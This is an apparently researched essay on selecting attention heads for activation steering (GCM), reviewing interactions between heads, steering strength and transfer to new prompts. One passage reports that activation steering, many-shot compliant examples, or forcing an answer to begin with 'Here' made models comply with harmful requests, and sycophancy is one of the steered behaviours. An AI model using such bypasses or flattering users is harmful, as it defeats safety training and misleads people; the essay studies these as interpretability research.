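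Knocking heads out on the verse prompt instead would detect head 2, because removing it would lower $R$ from 11 to 5. But removing head 1 would change $R$ by −5, nearly as much as the −6 for head 2, even though head 1 does the same thing whichever style the user asks for.

The two methods agree when the verse prompt switches a head off. For example, a head might keep the model writing prose by outputting 4 on the prose prompt and 0 on the verse prompt, with each unit lowering $R$ by 1. Patching in the verse-prompt output and knocking the head out both set its output to 0, which raises $R$ by 4. Knockouts can therefore find some useful heads, those that suppress verse in ordinary prose.

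Zero is also an arbitrary value for most heads. A head may output nearly the same vector on all ordinary text, and later layers may rely on it. Removing that vector can make the model less certain in general. As with patching, this can raise the score for reasons unrelated to verse, which may help explain why knockouts were the only variant that did not beat the baselines.

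## What is missed when heads are tested one at a time

GCM scores attention heads one at a time but steers with many at once. In Qwen1.5-14B, the top 1% of heads is 16 heads and the top 5% is 80. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues change all the selected heads' outputs together, so they rely on single-head scores to predict what the group will do. This works well if the heads' effects add up. But if some heads can replace one another, or have an effect only in combination, the highest-ranked heads may not form the best group.

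### Heads that replace each other and heads that need each other

Suppose heads A and B each output 0 on the prose prompt and 1 on the verse prompt, and let $R$ be 1 if the model writes verse and 0 if it writes prose. In one toy model, either head is enough to trigger verse, so $R = \max(A, B)$. In another, verse requires both, so $R = \min(A, B)$.

We can test a head by insertion, as GCM does, where we run the prose prompt with the head's output from the verse prompt. We can also test it by removal, where we run the verse prompt with the head's output from the prose prompt. The table shows how much $R$ changes in each test. For comparison, it includes a third model in which the effects add up, $R = (A + B)/2$.

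| | Insert one head | Insert both | Remove one head | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| The model needs both | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| The effects add up | +0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | −1 |

If either head alone is enough to trigger verse, inserting one at a time finds both, but removing one at a time finds neither because the other head still triggers verse. If the model needs both heads, insertion finds neither and removal finds both.

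GCM can find heads that move the model towards verse when patched on their own, including heads that duplicate each other, but not heads that do so only when patched together. Suppose two heads each push the model towards prose, and either is enough to keep it there. Patching one with its verse output stops it pushing towards prose, but the other still keeps the model writing prose. Both heads score zero, even though patching both would produce a poem.

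Real scores are continuous, so a missed head would usually score low rather than exactly zero. Let $R = A \times B$, with both heads at 0.2 on the prose prompt and 1 on the verse prompt. Inserting either head's verse value raises $R$ from 0.04 to 0.2, a gain of 0.16. Inserting both raises it by 0.96, three times the sum of the two separate gains.

Duplicate heads cause the opposite problem. Suppose A and B can replace each other and score 1 each, while head C independently adds 0.6. If we steer with the top two heads, we choose A and B and get a total effect of 1. Choosing A and C would have given 1.6.

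### How insertion and removal disagree in GPT-2

Insertion measures Pearl's indirect effect, $Y(0, Z(1)) - Y(0, Z(0))$, where 1 is the verse prompt and 0 is the prose prompt. Removal measures the amount lost, $Y(1, Z(1)) - Y(1, Z(0))$, so a useful head has a positive effect in both directions. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that removal minus insertion measures an interaction, or how much the head's effect depends on the rest of the model. The interaction is −1 when either toy head is enough and +1 when the model needs both.

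They measured the insertion and removal effects of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. In one prompt of each pair, a name occurs twice, as in the sentence about Anna and Tom, and the model has to continue with the other name. The second prompt has three different names. Across 1,000 pairs, the head with the largest insertion effect (2.58) ranked only twelfth by removal effect (0.29).

Nine heads that help detect the repeated name and pass on its position showed the reverse pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 when scored by removal, but between 19th and 139th when scored by insertion. Their outputs had little effect unless other heads were also responding to the repeated name.

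If verse works in a similar way, GCM would tend to find the later heads that directly promote a poem and miss earlier heads that support them. That would be a serious gap in an explanation of how the model writes verse. It matters less for steering, because changing one of these earlier heads alone would do little. But GCM would also miss a group of them that could steer well when changed together.

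### Chains of heads

If head A passes on the request for verse and a later head B turns it into line breaks, each gets the full score of 1 on its own, as in the chain from harmfulness to refusal. Inserting both still gives 1, because they carry the same information at two stages.

Removing either head also breaks the chain. A chain therefore looks like two duplicate heads under insertion and like two heads that are both needed under removal. To tell whether A works through B, we can insert A's verse output while holding B at its prose output. If A's effect disappears, it must have passed through B.

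A chain of five heads could take five of the 16 places in the top 1%, even though all five carry the same information. Steering the whole chain can also add that information twice. Suppose head A feeds into head B. If we add 1 to A's output, B outputs 1 in response, and if we then add another 1 to B's output, it becomes 2.

There are signs of such chains in GPT-2. Four heads that suppress the repeated name depend on the nine that detect and locate it, which gives 36 pairs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing one head in a pair always reduced the other's effect on the logit difference, by between 0.004 and 0.503.

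A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking saved his life, but the boulder did not save his life, because he would also have survived if it had never moved.

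The same thing can happen in a model if A activates B and also activates a head that cancels B's effect. Mueller thinks we should expect such failures by default, because information can usually travel from one component to another by many routes. The exception is a bottleneck that all the relevant information has to pass through.

Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier study had looked for the components that predict the next number in a list, keeping only those that affected the output. It found a component for succession in layer 3 but nothing upstream that explained it. When Mueller measured effects on that component's activation instead, he found earlier components that detect individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

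He recommends keeping at least some components that affect later components but not the output, though this makes the graph much larger and harder to read. For steering, however, there is no reason to keep a head whose effect always cancels out before it reaches the response.

### Redundant causes and backup heads

Mueller also discusses overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each is sufficient. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same moment. If Suzy had not thrown hers, the bottle would still have broken, and the same is true of Billy. Testing one rock at a time suggests that neither broke the bottle.

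In a related case, which philosophers call preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so Billy's passes through the space where it was. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed.

Backup heads work like Billy's rock. Wang and colleagues discovered them in 2023 while studying the two-name task in GPT-2 small. When they switched off the heads that copy the right name into the output, other heads had a larger direct effect on the answer. They identified eight such backups, four of which behaved like the heads they replaced. Mueller treats the "Hydra effect", which McGrath and colleagues reported the same year, as another case of preemption.

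Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the backups again and got a more complicated result. Removing the original heads changed the effects of three of the four backups that resemble them by at most 0.02, so these three seem to contribute about equally with or without the originals. The effect of another backup rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and a fifth went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). These results show that the eight heads are not all backups in the same sense. They don't show that the original finding was wrong, because the studies used different replacement values and Wang and colleagues selected the backups by their direct effects.

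GCM could miss a head if other heads act as backups for producing prose. Inserting the head's verse output replaces its prose output, and another head may compensate for the loss. This could happen with any behaviour that a model normally maintains in several ways, and ordinary prose is a likely candidate. Backups for producing verse would not cause GCM to miss heads, because GCM doesn't remove anything from the verse run.

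Mueller points to general evidence of redundancy, such as the fact that models can keep most of their performance after pruning. But he acknowledges that, when he wrote, no one had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. Components with similar functions usually add to one another's effects, and when they do, testing them one at a time still detects them. The GPT-2 experiments show that interactions can be large, but we cannot assume they will be as large for verse or refusal.

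### Groups in newer models

In *Matching Object or Relation?*, switching off the strongest relational head of Gemma-4-26B lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 100% to 86.7%, and switching off the three strongest lowered it to chance (50%). Someone who tested only the strongest head could easily have underestimated how much direct answers depended on the group.

These numbers don't prove that the heads duplicate each other. Accuracy changes only when the wrong answer overtakes the right one, so even if removing each head weakened the right answer by the same amount, most answers could stay the same until the third head was removed. The experiment also had only 60 judgements per condition and no comparison with removing three random heads. On a separate set of visual puzzles, removing the three relational heads did more damage than removing random ones. The model still scored 100% without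 them when it reasoned in words, so it needed them only when it answered directly.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compare concentrated and distributed mechanisms more clearly in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal record of this bit and measured how much more often the next state followed the changed bit than the original bit.

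They then removed 38 components one at a time to see which ones carried the effect. They did this for two sets of rules, based on the mathematical groups $Q_8$ and $D_8$. Most of the important candidates were attention edges, the links through which attention in one layer carries information from one token position to another.

| | $Q_8$ | $D_8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest single component | 94% of the effect | 24% of the effect |
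| Four attention edges together | Not needed | 68.7% of the effect |

The same edge in layer 22 was the strongest component in both cases. In $D_8$, the four edges together removed more than the sum of their separate effects, as we would expect if they partly replace one another. They also did better than about 99.6% of 1,000 random sets of four edges. Shih and colleagues chose the four using the single tests and two samples of data, then got almost the same average (68.4%) on eight new samples.

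The two tasks look nearly identical and use the same base model and training method, but only one has a single dominant edge. So we can't tell from the prompts whether verse will depend on one head or many. These tests also removed edges, while GCM inserts whole heads, so the percentages don't estimate what GCM would miss.

Removing a larger group of heads can even have a smaller effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 heads of GPT-2's known mechanism for the naming task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the difference by 1.44 when the mechanism was intact, but lowered it by 1.08 once the mechanism was gone. A head with a positive score in the normal model may therefore not help after many other heads have changed.

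### The mixed state that patching creates

Patching one head's output from a verse run into a prose run may create a combination of outputs that no prompt would produce, even though each output is ordinary on its own. By contrast, large steering vectors can push an activation itself outside the range that inputs produce, as Geiger and colleagues note.

Later layers may respond to the mixture in a way they never respond to ordinary text, or the inserted value may have no effect on them because all the other activations still favour prose. Shih and colleagues observed a case in which an inserted activation had almost no effect. They replaced the model's whole vector at the last token of the prompt with the vector from a prompt whose examples demonstrated the right task. Replacing it at one layer and every later layer made the model give the target answer on all 64 prompts. Replacing it at only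 the first of these layers produced 1.4% of the gain in Qwen and −1.5% in Llama, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A possible explanation is that later layers kept attending to the earlier tokens, which still came from the unhelpful prompt. The model naturally produces the inserted vector when it does the task, but the vector alone was not enough. A low insertion score can therefore mean that the rest of the run overrode the head's effect.

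Vaidvanathan and colleagues put a limit on how large the interaction can be:

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_{\text{head}}\| \cdot \|\delta_{\text{rest}}\| \cdot \max\|H\|$$

Here $\delta_{\text{head}}$ is the difference in the head's output between the prompts, and $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ is the corresponding difference in everything that bypasses the head. $H$ is again the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome. If the later layers respond linearly, the interaction is zero and both directions give the same score.

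Their measurements fit this. They compared the rankings from insertion and removal, where a correlation of 1 means the same order:

| Prompts | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A noun changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Three different names replace the repeated one | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Three different names replace the repeated one | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

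This is a limited argument for GCM's minimal pairs, because the bound depends on how much the activations differ, not on how many words differ. Changing "prose" to "verse" in the prompt changes almost the entire response. All three variants of GCM's score start from the prose prompt, so they cannot show how large the interaction is.

The correlation also doesn't measure distortion, since insertion and removal both create mixed states. Steering creates a mixed state too, so using one to choose heads for steering is not in itself a defect. But steering changes 16 or 80 heads at once, while GCM's scores come from changing only one.

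### Testing more than one head

Mueller recommends testing components in both directions and keeping any that have an effect in either. This would find the heads in both toy models above. He also recommends more varied prompts, because two components that respond to different things can have the same effect on a narrow dataset. For example, a component for geography and one for politics might both help predict country names, and we could separate them with text about only one subject.

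Testing in both directions can still miss every head. Suppose three heads carry the request for verse and any two are enough. Inserting one has no effect because a second is needed, and removing one has no effect because two remain. We have to change several heads at once to find them.

For Qwen, again assuming a tenth of a second per run, the costs are roughly as follows:

| Test | Patched runs | Time |
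|---|---|---|
| Insert each head | 160,000 | 4.4 hours |
| Insert and remove each head | 320,000 | 8.9 hours |
| Insert one chosen group together | 100 | 10 seconds |
| Insert every pair among the top 80 heads | 316,000 | 8.8 hours |
| Choose 16 heads one after another | 2.5 million | 3 days |
| Insert every pair of heads in the model | 128 million | 148 days |

Inserting the chosen group together takes so little compute that there is little reason to skip it. If the joint effect is much smaller than the sum of the single effects, the group probably contains duplicates or chains. If it is much larger, some of the heads depend on one another. Testing pairs among the top 80 would help show which ones, but it can't find useful heads that were left out because of their single scores.

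Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. We choose the best head, keep it inserted while testing all the others, add the one that helps most, and repeat. This avoids choosing duplicates, because once a head is in the group, its duplicate adds nothing. But greedy search fails when two heads only help together, since neither looks useful until we have chosen the other.

We could instead start with every head inserted and go through them one by one, restoring each head's prose output and leaving it restored if the score barely falls. In the toy models, this keeps one of two duplicates, both heads when the model needs both, and two heads when any two of three are enough. One sweep takes only about 160,000 runs. But the group it finds may depend on the order of the heads, and many small losses could add up over 1,600 steps. The method also works only if inserting all the heads makes verse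 much more likely.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations, or a recursive equivalent, is guaranteed to account for interactions between heads, and that this is intractable for current models. There are about 8 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 16 heads from 1,600. Someone steering a model can still test whether the chosen group works, but success would not show that these are the best 16 heads.

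## Steering with the selected heads

After ranking the heads, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues choose two settings. The first, $k$, is the percentage of heads to change, taken from the top of the ranking. The second, $\alpha$, multiplies the steering vector to set how strongly those heads are changed. With $k$ = 5% and $\alpha$ = 3 in Qwen1.5-14B, we change the outputs of the top 80 heads, using three times the vector derived from the prompt pairs.

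Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried 12 values of $k$ (every whole percentage from 1% to 10%, then 50% and 100%) and 10 values of $\alpha$ (1 to 10). They repeated these 120 combinations for three models, three behaviours, three ways of changing a head's output and five ways of choosing heads, for a total of 16,200 experiments on 50 prompts each.

### Three ways to change a head's output

Write $z$ for a head's current output at some token, and $\bar z_{\text{target}}$ and $\bar z_{\text{base}}$ for its average outputs on the target and baseline prompts. The simplest intervention, mean steering, overwrites the current output with the target average:

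$$z \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar z_{\text{target}}$$

Difference-in-means steering keeps the current output and adds the difference between the two averages:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,(\bar z_{\text{target}} - \bar z_{\text{base}})$$

The formulas in the preprint leave out $\alpha$, but its text makes clear that both vectors are scaled.

Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, which average (3, 1) on the target prompts and (1, 1) on the baseline prompts. The difference is (2, 0). If the head currently outputs (0.5, 2), the two interventions give:

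| | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the difference | (2.5, 2) | (10.5, 2) |
| Overwriting with the target mean | (3, 1) | (15, 5) |

At $\alpha$ = 1, both results are close to the head's output on a target prompt. At $\alpha$ = 5, the first number is 10.5 or 15, compared with averages of 1 and 3 on the two kinds of prompt. Both results are then far outside the range of the pairs, and later layers may never have received anything like them.

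The second number has the same average on both kinds of prompt, so it has nothing to do with verse. Addition leaves it at 2, which may be information about the current question. Overwriting replaces that value with five times the average. It therefore amplifies everything in the head's average output, including what the two kinds of prompt share.

Adding a difference of means and overwriting with a scaled mean have different effects on heads that output the same thing on every prompt. Geiger and colleagues point out that steering may work through such activations even though copying them between runs never has any effect. In GCM, patching such a head changes nothing, and neither does adding its difference of means, which is zero. But mean steering overwrites the head's output with a scaled mean, so $\alpha$ = 5 multiplies that output by five. When $k$ is 50% or 100%, mean steering may change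 many heads that do not contribute to the contrast.

The third intervention, representation fine-tuning (ReFT), learns its edit from examples:

$$z \leftarrow z + R^{\mathsf T}(Wz + b - Rz)$$

Here $R$ is a matrix with a few perpendicular rows of length 1. $Rz$ gives a few coordinates of the head's output, $Wz + b$ computes new values for them, and $R^{\mathsf T}$ maps the change back to the head's output. Training adjusts the edit until the model produces the target response from the baseline prompt. ReFT therefore needs the poems as well as the prompts, while the other two methods need only the prompts.

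In our example, suppose training gives $R = (1, 0)$, $W = (0, 0)$ and $b = 3$. The edit replaces the first number, 0.5, with 3, so the output becomes (3, 2). With a non-zero $W$, the new value could depend on the head's original output.

It is unclear exactly how the experiments used this formula. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues apply it to each activation in one passage, but in another they extract a steering vector from the trained weights. A fixed vector would not adapt to the current output as the formula does. They rescaled the ReFT vector to length 1, which improved its results, but kept the other vectors at their natural lengths because rescaling made their results worse. The same $\alpha$ can therefore mean a very different steering strength for ReFT than for the other methods.

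With heads chosen by activation patching, the average success rate over all settings, models and behaviours was 51% for adding the difference, 39% for overwriting and 31% for ReFT. These averages include many settings that are too weak or too strong, so they partly measure how sensitive each method is to the choice of setting. ReFT's average success at producing verse in SOLAR was 0%, but strengths of 1 to 10 may have been unsuitable for its rescaled vector.

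### A separate vector for each token position

In the February version of the preprint, each head has a separate steering vector for each token position, and each vector is applied at the same position in the prompt being steered. For the verse pairs, the difference of means is zero before the swapped word because the two runs are identical up to that point.

By this description, the vectors, like the patches used for scoring, change the prompt's activations but not the response's. *Where Steering Signals Come From* instead adds its vector only while the model generates text.

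Sankaranarayanan and colleagues do not state how they apply these vectors to prompts of other lengths. If a new prompt has 60 tokens and the longest prompt in the dataset has 40, the last 20 positions have no vector. One could leave those positions alone, reuse an existing vector, or count positions from the end of the prompt, and each choice would steer the model differently.

Prompts can differ in length even within a dataset. Suppose "love" is the 25th token in one haiku prompt and the 28th in another. If we count from the start, the average for position 25 combines a real difference from the first pair with a zero from the second. Counting from the end avoids this, because the same words always follow "love" or "hate". For the verse prompts, counting from the start lines up the instruction better but doesn't line up the ends of the questions.

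### What counted as a success

The models were Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-2-13B-DPO and SOLAR-10.7B, all trained to follow instructions. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rated each steered response for the target concept on a scale from 1 to 5, and for relevance and fluency on scales from 0 to 2. A response counted as a success only if it received the top mark on all three.

To check the judge, a single human annotator labelled about 200 examples for each kind of judgment. Agreement ranged from 0.82 for fluency and sycophancy to 0.95 for verse. These are good results, but each covers only one kind of judgment. If disagreements about relevance, fluency and refusal were independent, the judge and the annotator would agree on all three for only about 62% of responses. They would agree more often on the final verdict, since they could reject the same response for different reasons. With only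 one annotator, the check also doesn't measure how much people disagree with each other.

The judge rates the same statements as it did for the prompt pairs, so for refusal and sycophancy it only compares the steered response with the model's response before steering. The sycophancy comparison is fairly easy to pass by accident, since steering a random 1% of Qwen's heads at $\alpha$ = 1 passed it 22% of the time.

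The relevance test may have the opposite effect on refusals. It checks whether the response's topic is related to the instruction, and a short answer such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" has hardly any topic, so some clear refusals may have counted as failures. The refusal to write a speech about peace should pass more easily because it mentions peace.

### How success rises and collapses

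The table shows success rates for Qwen when we add the difference of means to heads chosen by activation patching. Each number comes from 50 prompts.

| Behaviour and strength | k = 1% | k = 5% | k = 10% | k = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, α = 1 | 0% | 2% | 12% | 76% |
| Refusal, α = 2 | 0% | 14% | 56% | 88% |
| Refusal, α = 5 | 0% | 80% | 78% | 50% |
| Refusal, α = 10 | 6% | 58% | 0% | 22% |
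| Sycophancy, α = 1 | 30% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Sycophancy, α = 2 | 46% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Sycophancy, α = 5 | 82% | 98% | 100% | 18% |
| Sycophancy, α = 10 | 98% | 96% | 76% | 0% |
| Verse, α = 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| Verse, α = 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Verse, α = 5 | 0% | 34% | 70% | 84% |
| Verse, α = 10 | 2% | 22% | 34% | 2% |

Stronger steering helps up to a point and then ruins the result, and that point usually comes earlier when more heads are steered. With 10% of heads steered, refusal rises from 12% at $\alpha$ = 1 to 88% at $\alpha$ = 6, then falls to 0% at $\alpha$ = 10. With all heads steered, refusal falls from 94% at $\alpha$ = 1 to 6% at $\alpha$ = 2.

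The collapse depends on more than the total amount of steering. Steering 10% of heads at $\alpha$ = 10 and 50% at $\alpha$ = 2 gives the same product of $k$ and $\alpha$, but the first produces no successful refusals and the second succeeds 88% of the time. Verse (34% against 90%) and sycophancy (76% against 100%) show the same pattern. Perhaps large changes to a few heads push their outputs too far from normal. But the highest-ranked heads may also differ more between the prompts, in which case the total change was not equal.

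Chains of heads are another possible reason for the collapse, because steering every head in a chain can add the same information more than once.

Success also changes abruptly between neighbouring settings. At $\alpha$ = 10, verse succeeds 80% of the time with 4% of heads but only 22% with 5%. At $\alpha$ = 5, the same 16 extra heads raise success from 18% to 34%. A score based on patching one head at its normal strength can't predict that these heads help at one strength and do harm at another.

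Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report success rates of at least 80% with at most 5% of heads for every model and behaviour except refusal in SOLAR. This is true of the best settings, but far fewer settings work for some behaviours than for others. With the same method as in the table, of the 50 Qwen settings that use at most 5% of heads, 36 reach 80% for sycophancy, 7 for refusal and 1 for verse. The researchers tested these settings on the same 50 baseline prompts that they used to build the vectors, so the best result is probably somewhat inflated.

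The success rate doesn't show why a response failed. At high settings the model may be writing nonsense, or fluent verse about the wrong subject. The preprint argues that GCM doesn't hamper the models' generative abilities, because a response has to be relevant and fluent to succeed. This is true of the successful responses, but it tells us little about the failed ones. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and problem solving, also fell as $k$ and $\alpha$ increased.

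Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) report similar damage in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They found that steering vectors make models worse at predicting text overall, although larger models are less affected.

### Transfer to new prompts

To test steering on other prompts, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used the best GCM ranking for each model and behaviour and added the difference of means. They drew 100 prompts from a new dataset with each of three random seeds, for 300 samples.

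| Behaviour | New prompts | Success across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Experts' opinions from the Sycophancy for NLP dataset | 10–30% |
| Refusal | Harmless requests from Alpaca | 40–80% |
| Verse | Creative writing prompts from Reddit WritingPrompts | 20–80% |

Sycophancy was the easiest behaviour to steer on the original prompts and the hardest on the new ones. One possible reason is that the prompts in each haiku pair differ in whether the user loves or hates a poem, while the new prompts test whether the model agrees with an expert. Making a model more critical of haiku may not make it more willing to disagree with an expert.

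The judge's question may also fit the new prompts badly. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues kept their earlier evaluation strategy, which treats a response as less sycophantic if it offers more suggestions or points out more flaws. This makes sense for a critique of a poem, but a model could disagree with an expert in one sentence without offering suggestions, and the judge might not count this as a success.

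Position-specific vectors could be another cause, since the new prompts have different lengths and put different words at each position. Choosing the settings on only 50 prompts could also have contributed. But both problems also apply to refusal and verse, which succeeded up to 80% of the time in some models, so they may have made transfer worse without being enough to prevent it. All three models used the same datasets, so the wide range for verse must come partly from differences between the models, their selected heads or their settings.

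Weak transfer is common in this kind of steering. Hao and colleagues found that steering works reliably only on prompts similar to those used to compute the vectors. They also found that the gains from adding samples diminished at around 80, so adding many more haiku of the same kind would probably not solve the problem.

We could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. We would first test new haiku in the same template. If success stayed near 100%, the choice of settings would be an unlikely cause. We could then add a neutral sentence to change the prompt's length, and afterwards replace the poem with an essay or a scientific claim. For claims, we should ask the judge whether the model agrees with the user.

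### Which activations the vectors come from

A vector's effect also depends on where we collect the activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* compares vectors built from prompts alone, from prompts with answers, and from answers alone. It reads either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens. The tests cover three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and targets such as emoji-heavy answers, refusals and mentions of coffee. The success rates, averaged over the models, were:

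| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Text full of emoji is a poor source for an emoji vector. The proposed explanation is that steering works best with activations from just before the behaviour, when the model is preparing to produce it. Activations from after an emoji may mostly record that the emoji has appeared.

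Averages over prompts and answers still work quite well. This may be because activations in the middle of an emoji-heavy answer also carry information about the next emoji. The study tested this by removing a direction, computed from activations just before the behaviour, from the prompt-and-answer vectors. Success fell from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma, from 52.7% to 33.4% in Qwen and from 23.1% to 14.9% in Llama.

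GCM's vectors for addition and overwriting come from prompts alone, which is the better choice according to these results. The comparison is indirect, because the study steers whole layers and GCM steers heads. GCM's vectors include one for the last token of the prompt, and we could check how much that position matters by steering there alone.

The study's best results came from subtracting activations for the same final question without the instructions or examples that ask for the behaviour. With averaged vectors in Gemma, success was 28.8% without subtraction, 60.1% with ordinary negative examples and 86.3% with the matched question. This supports GCM's use of minimal pairs, which also keep the question the same on both sides. But GCM subtracts activations for a prompt that asks for prose, so its vector may push away from prose as well as towards verse. Subtracting activations for the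 question with no style instruction would show whether the push away from prose helps.

All these success rates use the best layer and strength for each source, so they are higher than we should expect from settings fixed in advance. The main sources kept the same order when the settings were chosen on one set of questions and evaluated on another.

### Keeping the vector and changing the answer format

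An activation from just before the answer may also contain information about how the answer will be written. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with multiple-choice questions about social norms from the NormBank dataset. They built vectors from prompts in which A meant "taboo", B meant "normal" and C meant "expected". Then they kept the vectors fixed and gave the letters new meanings.

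A vector that steers towards "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning, whereas one that has learned to favour C should continue to favour C. We can't tell these apart with the original letters, where the average effect was 4.63 (measured as a change in the difference between two answers' log-probabilities). Under the five new assignments, the effect on the original letters was between 3.00 and 4.13. The effect on the original meanings was between −0.97 and 2.18, so in some cases steering moved the models away from the meaning it was supposed to favour.

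A part of the vector containing 15.4% of its squared length produced 96.3% of its effect on the letters. When Gao and colleagues instead built the vectors from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, the effect on the letters fell by 98.3%. A vector built from the position just before an answer can therefore be useful for steering but still be tied to one answer format.

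Steering individual attention heads, chosen with linear probes, also favoured the original letters on NormBank. But on Social Chemistry 101, another dataset of social judgments, vectors followed the meanings more than the letters under all five new assignments. Qwen2.5 also followed meanings more closely than letters in some tests where other models did the opposite.

GCM can't have this exact problem, because its responses have no option letters. Its vectors could still depend on how the model usually expresses a behaviour, such as the opening "I'm sorry" in a refusal or the list of faults in a critique. To test this, we could keep the haiku vectors fixed and ask the model to mark the poem out of ten. If steering makes the written critique harsher but leaves the mark unchanged, it has probably changed the style of the critique more than the model's verdict.

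Gao and colleagues also compared multiple-choice scores with open-ended responses in two Llama-2 models, using previously published vectors. The refusal vector had a large effect on the multiple-choice score but didn't increase refusal in open-ended responses. The sycophancy vector increased sycophancy in open-ended responses even though it slightly lowered the multiple-choice score. These mismatches are a good reason to evaluate verse, refusal and critiques from the generated text, as GCM does.

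### Whether a prompt could produce the steered state

Even when steering produces the right text, the model may reach it through a state that no prompt would create. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a version of this for vectors added to a whole layer at every token position. There are only countably many prompts, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a difference-of-means vector almost surely moves an activation to a point that no prompt produces. Even a vector designed to match another prompt's activation at one token almost surely fails to match that prompt's activation at the next.

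The researchers also tried to reconstruct prompts from activations in three small models, with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. The algorithm tries every possible token at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they took the nearest token instead, they usually got back the original prompt, which produced the unsteered response.

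The theorem covers only exact matches, so it is weaker than it may sound. A steered activation that differs from an ordinary one by a billionth counts as unreachable, although the model would almost certainly behave the same way with either. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches for future work. Their theorem also doesn't cover quantised models, which store numbers with low precision, though their experiments on one such model gave similar results.

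They looked for a prompt that produces activations close to the steered ones by showing the model up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. With enough examples, the model often complied with a new harmful request, as it did under steering. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. This suggests that examples and steering work differently, although many examples could also change the activations in ways unrelated to refusal.

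Even if no prompt can put a model in the same internal state as steering does, a prompt may still produce the same behaviour. In GCM, the target prompt is a request for verse, so we already know a prompt that produces it. Mishra and colleagues give a similar example for refusal. Making Llama-3.1-8B begin its answer with "Here" raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 39.7% to 98.1%, almost as high as the 100% achieved by steering. But in a model trained to withstand internal attacks, beginning the answer with "Here" never worked, while steering worked 91% of the time. Being able to steer a model into a behaviour is therefore poor evidence that users can get the same behaviour with text.

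For GCM, how far the steered activations are from ordinary ones matters more than whether they match exactly. For each new question, we could run the model on the verse prompt and measure the distance between the steered activations and the ones that prompt produces. The distance between the activations from two ordinary verse prompts would give a sense of scale. If the steered distance grew sharply at the settings where success collapses, this would support the idea that steering fails there because it pushes the model too far from its normal states.

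## Whether causal scores pick better heads and whether steering needs them

Computing GCM's scores is only worthwhile if they pick better heads for steering than simpler methods do. To test this, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran every steering experiment with five ways of choosing heads. Three used GCM's scores. For the fourth, they trained a linear probe on each head to distinguish baseline examples from target examples, then chose the heads with the most accurate probes, as in inference-time intervention, an earlier steering method. For the fifth, they chose heads at random.

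### Average success over all settings

The table shows average success rates over the three models, the three behaviours and all 120 combinations of $k$ and $\alpha$.

| How the heads are steered | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Linear probes | Random heads | Knockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the difference of means | 51% | 51% | 37% | 32% | 41% |
| Overwriting with the target mean | 39% | 38% | 37% | 27% | 16% |
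| ReFT | 31% | 32% | 29% | 24% | 21% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 34% | 27% | 26% |

The gradient estimate did as well as exact patching, so there is little reason to compute the exact scores for these models. Heads picked by either score beat random heads with every steering method. But most of the advantage over probes comes from one steering method, adding the difference of means, where activation patching leads by 14 percentage points. With the other two methods, it leads by only 2 or 3 points.

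The overall average for knockouts is also misleading, because they beat both baselines when we add the difference of means but do badly when we overwrite. Knockouts select heads that already affect the model's output on the baseline prompt, and overwriting such a head removes information that the rest of the model depends on. This might explain why overwriting does worse than adding, although nobody has tested it.

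Individual cases vary more than the averages suggest:

| Model and behaviour | Steering method | Activation patching | Linear probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal | Adding | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| SOLAR, verse | Adding | 46% | 15% | 13% |
| OLMo, refusal | Adding | 55% | 58% | 28% |
| Qwen, verse | Overwriting | 20% | 45% | 10% |
| SOLAR, verse | Overwriting | 13% | 33% | 5% |
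| OLMo, verse | ReFT | 33% | 25% | 43% |

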